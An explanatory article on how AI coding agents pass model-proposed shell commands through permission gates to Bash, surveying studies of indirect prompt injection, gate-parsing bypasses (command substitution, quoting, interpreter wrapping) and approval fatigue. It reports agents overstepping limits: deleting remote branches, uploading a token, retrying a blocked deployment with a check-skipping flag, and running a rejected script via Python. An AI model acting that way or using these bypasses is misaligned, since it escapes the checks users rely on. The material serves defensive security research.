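# How AI coding agents run commands, and where that can fail: parsing, validation and process spawning

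## What happens between a model's proposed command and a running process?

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, change and run software. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer starts the agent in a project directory, its workspace, and gives it a task in plain language. The agent searches files, edits them, runs the tests and reads the results, often for many rounds without help. Much of this work goes through a shell, a program such as Bash that interprets a line of text, rewrites parts of it and starts the programs named in it.

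The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds its context, receives its requests and carries them out. One part of the harness, the command gate, parses each proposed command and decides whether to allow it, ask about it or deny it. Gates have a poor record so far. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval.

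### One command from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks how many TODO comments remain in a project. A sensible model would propose this line:

`grep -r 'TODO' src | wc -l`

The program `grep` searches every file under the directory `src` and prints the lines that contain "TODO". The vertical bar is a pipe, which feeds those lines into a second program, `wc`. The option `-l` makes `wc` print only the number of lines.

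The proposed command line reaches the harness as data. Anthropic's *bash tool*, the developer documentation for Claude's shell tool, shows a structured record with an identifier, the tool's name, and an input whose only field, "command", holds the whole line as one string. The record does not mark where one program's words end and the next program's begin.

The gate has to work that out itself, and the eight production agents that Li examined differ in how they do it. Roo Code uses a tokenizer, a routine that cuts text into words. Cline relies mainly on text patterns. Continue has a hand-written parser, and the other five (Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, OpenCode and Mistral Vibe) build a syntax tree with a parsing library called tree-sitter. For the example, any of these methods should find two simple commands, one that runs `grep` with three arguments and one that runs `wc` with one.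 According to WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules*, the documentation for an agent named CodeBuddy, CodeBuddy then splits the line at shell operators, including pipes, and evaluates each subcommand separately, so a deny rule that matches only `wc` would still stop the entire line.

Rules then turn the parse into a verdict of "allow", "deny" or "ask". If the verdict is "allow", the harness goes ahead, and if it is "deny", the harness runs nothing. If it is "ask", the harness escalates the command to a person or another reviewer instead of running it automatically. Few developers would object to a search and a line count, so we will assume the verdict is "allow".

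The harness then starts a process. All eight of Li's agents hand the approved text to a system shell. Seven launch `/bin/bash` or `/bin/sh` as a child process, and Roo Code sends the text to the shell in its terminal. OpenOxide's *Command Execution*, a third-party reading of the source code of three agents at fixed versions, found that OpenCode gave the command no keyboard input, so that it could not hang waiting for someone to type, and killed it and all its children after two minutes by default. Codex allowed ten seconds and cut the output off at one mebibyte. Aider set no time limit and left the user to stop runaway commands with Ctrl-C.

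The operating system or a virtual machine may also sandbox the process, limiting what it can read, write or reach. This control is separate from the gate. In Claude Code, according to the University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, permission rules act inside the agent's own process before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on Bash and every process Bash starts.

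Finally, the harness collects the output and returns it to the model as the result of the tool call. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as a loop in which the harness assembles context, the model plans an action, the harness authorizes it and then executes it or routes it elsewhere, and the outcome becomes part of the context for the next turn. The last step matters for security because the model reads everything the command returns. The example returns only a number, but without the line count it would return text from every matching file.

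### A string for the shell, a list for the kernel

On Linux, programs start through a request to the kernel named `execve`. As the manual page, Ubuntu's *execve*, explains, the caller supplies the path of a program file, an argument vector and a set of environment variables. The argument vector is a list of separate strings, by convention with the program's name first. For the search in the example it would be:

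`["grep", "-r", "TODO", "src"]`

The kernel passes these strings on unchanged. It does not split them at spaces or give special meaning to a vertical bar or an asterisk. If a harness split the example line at its spaces and passed all the words directly to `grep`, `grep` would treat the bar and `wc` as the names of two more files to search. GNU `grep` would also read `-l` as its own option for listing file names, so the ​command would not produce a line count. To use a pipe without a shell, a harness has to create the pipe and start both programs itself.

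When a harness uses a shell, it still goes through `execve`, but the program it starts is Bash, and the argument vector has three strings: `bash`, the option `-c`, and the complete command line. The kernel receives the pipe and both program names as text inside one argument. Bash then parses and executes that text, following the seven steps listed in *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, a page of GNU's Bash manual.

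| Step | What Bash does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Takes its input from a file, a terminal or the string after `-c` | The whole line |
| 2. Split | Breaks the input into words and operators, following the quoting rules | Six words and one operator |
| 3. Parse | Groups these into simple and compound commands | A pipeline of two simple commands |
| 4. Expand | Rewrites the words | The quotation marks around TODO disappear |
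| 5. Redirect | Connects input and output to files where the line asks for it | Nothing to do |
| 6. Execute | Finds each program and starts it | `grep` and `wc`, each in its own process |
| 7. Wait | Waits for the end and collects an exit status | The status of `wc` |

GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions* gives the order of operations within step four. Bash first expands braces, which can turn one pattern into several words. Then, from left to right, it replaces a tilde with a home directory, variables with their values, arithmetic with its result, and command substitutions with their output. It then splits the results into words, replaces filename patterns with the names of matching files, and finally removes the quotation marks.

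By the time a program starts, its arguments may have little in common with the text the model wrote. For example, Anthropic's documentation uses `ls *.py`, which lists the Python files in a directory. The command has two words, but in a directory with forty Python files, `ls` receives an argument vector of forty-one strings. The gate cannot determine those strings from the text alone, because they depend on what is in the directory at that moment. With command substitution, Bash has to run the inner command before it can determine the words of the outer one, so programs can start during step four.

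Even the name of the program waits until then. According to the Bash Reference Manual's *Simple Command Expansion*, Bash takes the first word that remains after expansion as the command name. It then looks the name up, in the order that GNU's *3.7.2 Command Search and Execution* gives: first among shell functions, then among the commands built into Bash, then in each directory on the search path. Only at this point does the word `grep` come to mean a particular file on the disk. (`execve` itself does no such search. It takes a path.)

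Bash creates a separate process for each half of the pipeline. Each process then calls `execve`, which replaces its copy of Bash with `grep` or `wc`. Open files and pipes stay open through the replacement by default, so Bash can connect the pipe before starting the programs. The harmless line leads to three `execve` calls in total, one by the harness to launch Bash and two by Bash to run `grep` and `wc`.

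A pipeline's exit status can mislead a model even without an attacker. According to GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines*, it is normally the exit status of the last command. If the directory `src` does not exist, `grep` fails, but `wc` successfully counts zero lines, so the pipeline returns a success status. An agent that checks only the count and the status will conclude that the project has no TODO comments.

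Direct execution avoids the shell's splitting and expansion, but other kinds of interpretation can still happen. If the file at the given path is a script whose first line names an interpreter, the kernel starts that interpreter to run the script. However a program is started, its own code determines what its arguments mean.

### The gate as a formula

Li gives this arrangement a formal definition, which is short and worth having in full. A parse-then-shell gate is a triple:

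G = (parse, rules, κ)

For a command string *s*, the function *parse* produces a list of simple commands, and *rules* maps that list to a verdict:

δ(*s*) = rules(parse(*s*)) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}

If the verdict is "allow", the gate sends the raw string *s* to a system shell under a confinement setting κ(*s*), which the gate may choose. In the example, parse(*s*) is a list of two commands, `grep` and `wc`, the rules allow both, and Bash receives the original line.

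Under this definition, the gate bases its verdict on parse(*s*) and then discards the parse. Bash receives *s* and parses it again with its own grammar. The approval therefore applies to the gate's parse of the command, and nothing in the design ensures that Bash's parse will match it.

Li writes a command's effects as Eff(*s*, σ), meaning the processes that start and the lasting changes to files when Bash runs *s* without confinement in a state σ. The state consists of the workspace, the files outside it and the inherited environment variables. The formula for the verdict uses only the command's text, but the effects depend on both the text and the state, so the same approved command can do different things on two machines, or on one machine an hour later.

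Li adds a policy that divides effects into permitted and prohibited, to define when a gate has failed. A string is "active" if running it produces at least one prohibited effect, and a violation occurs when the gate returns "allow" for an active string. Malformed commands that do nothing don't count as violations. Commands for which the gate returned "ask" don't count either, whatever the user did next, so the definition covers only the software's decisions and excludes the human reviewer's.

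A violation can occur when the gate splits a line into commands differently from Bash. Even when both split it the same way, harm can come from a permitted program's arguments, a variable set on the same line or a redirection. The gate may also select a κ that is weaker than the sandbox the user configured. Li also found more ordinary faults, such as rules that take precedence in the wrong order.

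One reason to pass the command string to Bash is convenience. Models write shell commands fluently, and pipes, patterns and variables save a lot of work. Passing the string along makes all of Bash's features available, whereas an agent that parses commands itself has to reimplement as much of Bash as its users need.

### Where a bad command comes from

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) assume an adversary who can influence text that the agent reads but has no shell on the host, since someone with a shell would not need to get past the gate. Instructions hidden in a README file, a bug report or a tool's output can steer what the model proposes, and researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which issue titles alone induced shell commands in a mirror of the workflow that Cline used to triage incoming reports.

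Li's adversary also controls the files, symbolic links, local scripts and Git metadata in the workspace. This assumption is realistic because developers often clone other people's repositories. Li treats everything outside the workspace as trustworthy, including the installed programs, the host's configuration and the environment variables that the agent inherits. Zhu and colleagues also count agent instructions, reusable skills, tool interfaces, stored memory, external services and the user's own input as places where an attack can enter.

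Chen and Lin also assume that the adversary knows all of the gate's rules. This is plausible because projects often keep their rule files in the same Git repository as the source code, where anyone with access to the repository can read them. Chen and Lin place the trust boundary at the gate. An adversary may control anything before it, including the model, while the components after it carry out whatever the gate allows.

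The adversary wants to write or destroy files, run code of their choosing, or steal secrets such as passwords and access tokens. Studies differ in which of these they count. Chen and Lin describe stealing credentials as a typical goal, and their experiments include commands that read files. Li excludes attacks that only make the machine unusable and those that read files outside the workspace, so a low violation rate in *ParseGap* would not be evidence that a gate protects secrets.

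An agent can take a dangerous action even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do so. It may be overeager and do more for the user's goal than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. A prompt injection may have hijacked it. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic does not currently see in practice. In three examples of overeager behavior from the company's internal incident log, one agent deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted migrations against a production database.

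Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. That is right for the gate, since a deleted database is gone whatever the motive. But the cause affects how often a given gap in the gate will matter. An attacker who has read the rules will look for a command they miss, whereas a confused model will find one only by accident. Overeager models fall in between. In one of Anthropic's cases, a check stopped a deployment and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check, much as an attacker would have done.

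### Allow, ask and deny

Most agents express their rules as lists. In the general model that Chen and Lin describe, a denylist names commands that must not run, an allowlist names commands that may run without asking, and everything else goes to a reviewer, usually the user. The denylist has the highest precedence. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uses the same order but adds explicit ask rules between the deny and allow rules. The first matching rule in that order determines the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific. A developer who denies every command for `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, therefore cannot use an allow rule to let a single harmless one through.

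The rules are text patterns. In CodeBuddy, a rule can name an exact command, give a prefix, or contain a wildcard that stands for any characters. A single space can change what a rule matches. OpenOxide notes that in Claude Code's syntax, `git diff *`, with a space before the asterisk, matches `git diff HEAD` but not the separate command `git diff-index`, while `git diff*` matches both.

Chen and Lin formally define a deny rule as a function that takes a command and its arguments and returns true or false. A denylist blocks a command if any of its rules returns true. These rules check the command as written, but its effect becomes known only when it runs. A denylist also does not block commands that its writers failed to anticipate. In the three-list model, such a command goes to the reviewer unless an allow rule matches it first, so the scheme's safety depends a good deal on how well the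 reviewing works.

Developers also run agents without a user interface, in scripts and automated build systems, where there may be no one to approve a command marked "ask". OpenCode's non-interactive mode turns every "ask" into "allow", and Continue's allows Bash commands by default. Li classes such settings as permissive modes and reports them separately from genuine bypasses. This seems fair to the vendors, who document the behaviour, though it may still surprise a developer who wrote careful "ask" rules.

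### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code originally asked for approval for every file write and Bash command by default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, but gives no sample size or period. Research papers, including Chen and Lin's, repeat the figure. Anthropic attributes the acceptance rate to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

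The 93% acceptance rate alone does not support Chen and Lin's conclusion that the ask list has largely become a second allowlist and that the denylist provides the real protection. If 93% of the proposed commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of them. Supporting the conclusion would require data on how users respond to the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has since provided better evidence. It puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97% and reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment without knowing what behaviour the study measured. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and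 about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer with a production database at stake. Anthropic also published the study to justify its move to automated approval, which is another reason for caution. Still, 13.6% is so low that real developers could catch dangerous commands at several times that rate and still miss most of them.

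People also remove the prompts altogether. Claude Code lets a user permanently approve a Bash command for a project directory, so a user who tires of being asked about a command may move it from the ask list to the allowlist. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for Bash by hand by June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% had a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Those rules are nearly as permissive, because an interpreter will run whatever program it receives. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

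Auto mode, the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans since August 2026, uses a second model, a classifier, to review actions instead of a person. Permission rules still apply first, except that Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. The classifier then judges most of the remaining actions based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without seeing the agent's explanations or tool output. After it refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks a person to decide again. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. On a harder and much smaller set of 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic, an earlier version let 17% through, mostly because it interpreted something the user had said as consent to more than the user had meant.

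## How much of the risk lies in the model, and how much in the software around it?

For a prohibited command to do damage, the model has to propose it and the harness has to let it take effect. The chance of harm on a given task is therefore a product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(proposed) × P(takes effect | proposed)

Training a model to ignore injected instructions reduces how often it proposes the injected commands, and a stricter gate or a sandbox reduces how often proposed commands take effect. To measure either contribution, researchers have to hold one component fixed and change the other. In two preprints from late 2026, Zhu and colleagues kept one model and changed the harness settings, while Li kept the harnesses and changed the model.

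### One model, many harness settings

Zhu and colleagues built 23 coding tasks and planted misleading material in the files, tool descriptions and web services that the agent would encounter. The material presents an unauthorized action as a normal part of the job. In one task, the user asks for a scheduler that retries failed jobs, along with some maintenance and release work. The project's maintenance and release materials call for five actions that the user never requested and the task doesn't require, including purging a queue, uploading a build token and deleting recovery snapshots.

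When the agent stops, automatic checks inspect files, databases and server logs. Some test whether the agent did the requested work, and the share of these that pass is the utility. Others test whether the attacker got what they wanted, and the share of these that pass is the attack success rate. Both rates are calculated over checks rather than trials, so an agent that purges the queue but leaves the snapshots alone gives the attacker a partial success.

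All 2,500 trials used the model GLM-5.2. Zhu and colleagues ran six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot) in fresh containers, with ten trials for each combination of task, harness and setting. They changed one security setting at a time. For each setting, the table pools the harnesses in which they could test it both on and off.

| Setting | Harnesses | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on |
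|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6 | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
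| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Auto-approve makes the harness skip its confirmation prompts, so in that row "on" is the less protected state. Turning it on more than tripled the attack success rate. With auto-approve off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the prompts in place of a person. The 29.2% success rate therefore reflects that model's decisions, and a developer who clicks through prompts as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment might let through considerably more attacks.

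With auto-approve off, results differed widely between harnesses that shared a model and a reviewer. Attack success was 81.7% in Codex CLI and 3.3% in Gemini CLI, though the two completed nearly the same amount of legitimate work. No attack succeeded in Qwen Code, but it passed only half of its utility checks. The reviewer could act only on the requests a harness sent it, which may explain part of the difference. The figures also depend heavily on the scheduler task, which has five attack checks and supplies 50 of the 60 checks per harness. The auto-approve comparison included only one other task.

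Network isolation and read-only mode stopped nearly all attacks but lowered utility by 24.5 and 34.0 points, respectively. Of the 162 utility checks lost to network isolation, 161 required the network. In a task about repairing a project's dependencies, isolation kept the agent from downloading a package, which also prevented the planted callback that installing it would have triggered. Read-only mode has a similar problem, since an agent that cannot change files cannot fix code. Its security benefit is also hard to judge, because only ten of 120 attack checks succeeded without it.

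The command lists did much less harm to utility. The allowlist halved attack success and lowered utility by 1.5 points, while the denylist nearly eliminated attack success and utility rose by 5.2 points. Utility can rise because some attacks also spoil the legitimate work. In two harnesses, for instance, the denylist stopped a planted step that had made reports invalid by putting signing-key material into them.

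Zhu and colleagues tested denylists and allowlists on different tasks with different attacks, so their results don't show that denylists work better. The attacks also did not change in response to the rules, whereas the adversary that Chen and Lin assume has read the denylist and would choose another command.

An agent also found a gap in the allowlist without such an adversary. In one Qwen Code trial, the gate rejected an unauthorized script that the planted material described as a required check. The agent finished its legitimate validation and then ran the script through Python, which the allowlist permitted. All six utility checks and all three attack checks passed. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without running the script.

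Settings with the same name can also do different things. Path restriction, which limits the files an agent may touch, cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but attack success in Claude Code stayed at 97.5%. Under project trust, which limits what a repository may supply to the agent, Gemini CLI refused to start in an untrusted workspace in all 40 trials. These refusals account for the entire loss of utility under this setting. The other four harnesses kept working, and attack success against them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

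These results leave little doubt that harness settings matter, but the size of their effect depends on the model, GLM-5.2. Any setting would have less to stop if the model ignored more of the planted instructions, and the same setting might seem less effective if the model tried harder to get around refusals.

### Which protections are on by default

The six came from a wider survey of 40 harnesses (27 open-source and 13 closed-source). Zhu and colleagues checked each of the 40 for ten mechanisms, the nine in the table plus audit logging. Three language models and two researchers independently rated all 400 pairs of harness and mechanism, using official documentation and, where available, source code. They confirmed 205 as implemented and 83 as absent, and could not settle the remaining 112. The two researchers agreed more closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the three models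 did (0.67).

Of the 205 implemented mechanisms, 109 are off by default. Auto-approve is safer off, and 26 of the 30 harnesses that have it leave it off by default. But 30 of the 31 harnesses with a read-only mode also leave that off. Limits on external tools are on by default in 22 of 29. A developer who keeps the default settings may therefore lack protections that the product could provide.

Buyers of closed-source products often can't find out which mechanisms those products include. The raters could not settle 53% of the ratings for closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones. They could not determine whether any of the closed-source harnesses had a prompt-injection filter. The six harnesses in the benchmark had at most one mechanism missing or unresolved, so they are probably better equipped than most.

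### The same harnesses, two models

*ParseGap* first tests the agents' command checkers without a model. Li submitted command strings to the eight agents' unmodified checkers, at fixed versions from November 2026. Li also ran each string under GNU Bash 5.2, in a container with no network access and a freshly reset workspace. A tracing tool recorded which programs started, and Li checked the workspace and monitored locations outside it before and after each run to identify lasting changes. Li then compared these effects with each checker's verdict.

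With this method, a researcher does not have to predict what Bash will do. Li discarded strings with no prohibited effect, which left 4,174 test cases, including replays of 33 published attacks and 2,685 commands produced by automatic mutation. The main policy was read-only and allowed 18 inspection programs, six Git subcommands and restricted forms of two other programs. Li repeated some tests with a policy for ordinary development and with one built around a denylist.

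Li traced the violations mainly to parsing, confinement and the behaviour of permitted programs, which Li calls utility divergence. All eight checkers let a permitted program cause the prohibited effect in some cases.

Li then ran the complete products with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model received 46 trials built around commands with prohibited effects. In 33, the user had configured restrictions, such as an allowlist or a read-only mode, and in the other 13, the product's default mode permitted the effect. Li also ran 28 control trials per model, which confirmed that each gate still allowed a harmless command and blocked a forbidden one.

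| Outcome of the restricted trials | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused and ran no shell command | 0 | 6 |
| The model altered the command, and the gate escalated it | 0 | 2 |
| The gate blocked the original command | 1 | 1 |
| The prohibited effect occurred | 32 | 24 |
| Total | 33 | 33 |

Luna issued a shell command in all 33 trials and 32 took effect, so the formula at the start of this section gives 33/33 × 32/33, or 97.0%. DeepSeek issued one in 27 trials and 24 took effect, which gives 27/33 × 24/27, or 72.7%. The whole gap of eight trials comes from the model's behaviour. DeepSeek refused six times, and twice it wrapped the command in extra text that happened to trigger an approval prompt in Mistral Vibe. The only gate that blocked a command was a check in Qwen Code, which blocked one from each model.

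Neither rate estimates how often developers will suffer such an attack. Li instructed the models directly to run the test commands, so the trials are weak evidence of how often a model would propose them in ordinary work. Li also chose commands to exercise weaknesses found in the earlier tests, so the gates, unsurprisingly, rarely stopped them. The trials do show that each of the seven products with configured restrictions produced a prohibited effect with each model.

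A smaller set of trials placed the instructions in a README file, which is closer to a real attack. Across OpenCode and Roo Code, Luna produced the prohibited effect in all nine of its trials and DeepSeek in three of its nine. This suggests that the choice of model may matter more when the instructions come from a file than when they come from the user, although nine trials per model are very few.

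Other researchers cannot yet repeat all of this work because Li withheld the exact commands for unpatched flaws under a 90-day disclosure period. The study also covers only Linux and one version of Bash. Li designed a replacement for the gates and so has some interest in showing that they fail, though the study relies on recorded effects, which leave less room for bias than a researcher's judgement.

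### Reading the advisory count

Li counted 171 shell-approval advisories, which are evidence about the software alone, since a vendor can fix such flaws without changing the model. But 113 of them, about two thirds, concern one open-source agent, OpenClaw. The other 58 are spread over ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

OpenClaw's share reflects how closely people have examined it as well as how it was built. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories of all kinds between 31 January and 15 April 2026, of which 77 concerned the component that decides whether commands may run. More than half of the 470 arrived late in that period, as the project's disclosure process matured and more researchers took part. The count shows that defects in command checks are common, but it can't be used to rank products, because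 one with few advisories may have had little scrutiny rather than sound checks.

### The case for choosing a safer model

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that provides some of the best evidence on differences between models. The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. An attack usually succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

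The rates are not a reliable ranking, because participants could choose where to put their effort. The conditions also favoured attackers, who could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. Even so, uneven effort alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model shifted attack success by 22 to 31 points in tests with malicious repositories, while changing the harness shifted it by at most 9.1. HarnessSecurity-Bench found large harness effects, but it switched off controls inside a harness rather than exchanging one harness for another, so the results need not conflict. For example, two products can resist attacks about equally well and both become much less safe once the user turns on auto-approve.

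Most studies that vary both the model and the harness, the software around it, find that both contribute to the risk. In *ClawSafety* (2026), moving Claude Sonnet 4.6 from one harness to another raised attack success from 40.0% to 48.6%. Within a single harness, the gap between Sonnet and the next safest model was 15 points. *SkillHarm* (2026), which tested malicious add-on instructions known as skills, moved two models into the same third-party harness, OpenCode. Attack success fell for GPT-5.4, which moved from Codex, and rose sharply in one of the two attack settings for Claude Opus 4.7, which moved from Claude Code. Opus still resisted attacks better than GPT-5.4 when both ran in OpenCode, so its advantage came partly from the model and partly from Anthropic's harness.

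The largest comparison, *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), covers 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses. It pairs each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless version of the same work, and scores an agent's safety on a task only if the agent can complete the harmless version. Otherwise, an agent too weak to install any package would look safe because it never installed a malicious one. Feng and colleagues found that the choice of harness mattered more for stronger models, while weaker models remained vulnerable in every harness.

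*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) offers a possible reason. It ran the same model on identical repositories in two harnesses. Claude Code pauses before execution, which gives the model a chance to act on possible problems it detects. Copilot CLI runs the command and reports afterwards, and Claude Opus refused one of the attacks in only about a third of runs there. On a variant of that attack, Copilot CLI did better than Claude Code because of its security-oriented prompt. A harness can therefore help a model act on the problems it detects, but can do little if the model detects none.

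The formula is always valid, but P(proposed) depends on the harness as well as the model, because the harness builds the prompt and controls what the model sees. P(takes effect | proposed) also depends partly on the model. The Qwen Code agent, for example, changed it by switching to Python after a rejection.

### Why refusal is not access control

An access control allows or blocks an action according to a rule that the requester's arguments cannot change. A model's refusal depends on how it interprets its input, some of which the attacker may have written, and it varies between runs. In the public competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If we treat attempts as independent, an attacker with a success rate of 8.5% has an even chance of at least one success after eight attempts. At 0.5%, it takes about 140. The lower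 rate is a real improvement, but a malicious file in a popular repository could reach 140 agents without further effort from its author.

Feng and colleagues found that agents sometimes explicitly identified a risk and then took the harmful action anyway. In their benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 92.0% of the harmless tasks but caused verified harm on 20.9% of the risky ones.

Using a second model for approval adds a check, but that check also depends on a model's judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that hidden text in an untrusted codebase could lead the model-based approval modes of Claude Code and Codex to permit malicious code.

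The gates in Li's trials were not reliable access controls either. But a gate that misreads a command will normally misread it again under the same configuration, so a vendor can reproduce the fault, fix it and add a test. An attacker who finds the fault first can expect to exploit it on every machine with the same version and rules. The model's refusal may then be the only thing that stops the command, as happened with DeepSeek in six of the restricted trials. A model can also refuse actions that no rule mentions, such as deleting snapshots as instructed in a maintenance note.

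A developer has good reason to prefer a model that resists prompt injection, since it will send fewer dangerous commands to the software that checks them. But if a command must never run, or a secret must never leave the machine, the software around the model has to enforce that restriction even when the model follows every injected instruction.

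## Why can the checker and the shell read the same command differently?

After the gate approves a command, Bash parses it again and can interpret its structure differently. Researchers call such a mismatch between two programs reading the same text a parser differential. It is dangerous when the gate finds only permitted commands and Bash finds something more.

### One line of text, several argument vectors

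Suppose the developer's environment contains a variable named `DOCS` that lists the files of a manual. An agent could count the words in the manual with this line:

`wc -w $DOCS`

A simple gate splits the line at its spaces and finds the program `wc`, the option `-w` and the word `$DOCS`. Since `wc` only counts, the gate allows the line, and the harness passes it to Bash.

Bash starts with the same three words, but then replaces `$DOCS` with the variable's value. Because the line has no quotation marks around the variable, Bash also splits the value into separate words. By default it splits at spaces, tabs and line breaks, according to Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey of open-source agents from June 2026, but another variable, `IFS`, can specify different characters. Finally, Bash expands any filename pattern in the result. The arguments that `wc` receives therefore depend on what the variable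 holds:

| Value of `DOCS` | What `wc` receives | Strings |
|---|---|---|
| `guide.txt` | `["wc", "-w", "guide.txt"]` | 3 |
| `intro.txt guide.txt` | `["wc", "-w", "intro.txt", "guide.txt"]` | 4 |
| `*.txt`, in a directory with forty text files | `wc`, `-w` and forty filenames | 42 |
| Nothing | `["wc", "-w"]` | 2 |

If the variable is empty, Bash drops the word, and `wc` counts whatever arrives on its standard input. These differences are harmless here, but they can defeat a rule that permits `wc` with at most one file. A gate that counts the words in the text will always find one file, even when Bash passes several.

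The quotation marks make Bash keep `"$DOCS"` as a single word whatever its value, so the gate can count the arguments, but it still can't determine the value of the last one.

Let argv(*s*, σ) be the argument vectors that Bash produces from a command string *s* in a state σ. In the table, *s* stays the same, but argv(*s*, σ) takes four different values, and the gate's parse(*s*) can match at most one of them. No parser that uses only the text can predict the argument vectors in every state, however closely its grammar follows Bash's.

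A gate could also read the environment and the workspace, but it would then have to reproduce Bash's expansion rules exactly, and files could still change between the check and when the command runs. With command substitution, the gate would have to run the inner command before deciding whether to allow it.

Li distinguishes this uncertainty from mistakes about grammar. *ParseGap* formally defines a parse divergence by comparing the gate's list of commands and words with Bash's list before expansion, so a gate that finds three words in `wc -w $DOCS` has parsed it correctly. A divergence exists only if the lists differ in their words or command boundaries and that difference leads the gate to allow the command. Developers can fix such mistakes with a better parser, but it cannot supply missing information about the state.

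### From first words to syntax trees

The crudest method is to check only the first word. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests an automated system that searches an agent's source code for vulnerabilities and then tries to exploit them. The test set of 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects includes one in AutoGPT, an open-source agent. The vulnerable code checked the text before the first space against the rules, then passed the entire line to a shell. Given the earlier example, `grep -r 'TODO' src | wc -l`, such a check would examine `grep` but not `wc`.

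Rejecting any line that joins two commands would not have been enough, because a permitted first word may itself be a shell or another interpreter, which will run whatever code its arguments contain. When Liang and colleagues had Codex audit the software, it reported the problem with joined commands but missed the interpreters, so a developer who relied on its report might have fixed only the first problem. Liang and colleagues conclude that the harness must either check the same structured operation that it will execute or stop using a shell.

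Many gates instead check the whole line against regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A pattern can find a program's name anywhere in the line, but it matches only particular spellings, and Bash accepts many spellings of the same command. For instance, Bash removes quotation marks after the gate has checked the line, so a name with quotation marks inside it can fail to match and still start the program. Patterns also cause false alarms. A pattern for `date` will match `echo "date unknown"`, which only prints two words.

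Adding more patterns doesn't solve this. Adversa AI tried five techniques against Hermes, the open-source agent that prompted the GuardFall survey, and all five got past its thirty patterns for dangerous commands. Regular expressions also cannot describe structures that nest to any depth, and Bash lets command substitutions nest without limit.

A tokenizer comes closer to Bash because it applies shell-style quoting rules as it cuts the text into words and operators. It handles the quotation marks correctly in most cases, but it may not look inside the words. Consider this harmless command:

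`echo "Today is $(date)"`

A tokenizer returns two words, `echo` and one long string, but Bash runs `date` first and inserts its output into the string. A gate that checks only the first word of each command would approve `echo` and let `date` run unchecked. The two tokenizing gates that Adversa AI classed as defective, in Cline and Roo Code, both wrongly treated quoted arguments as inert.

A syntax tree can represent the nesting. For the same line, the tree has a node for `echo` and, inside that command's argument, another for `date`, so the gate can apply its rules to both. Most of Li's agents use tree-sitter, a library designed for text editors, which need a usable tree even when the programmer has typed only half a line. This tolerance for incomplete input is questionable in a gate, which should stop when the text makes no sense.

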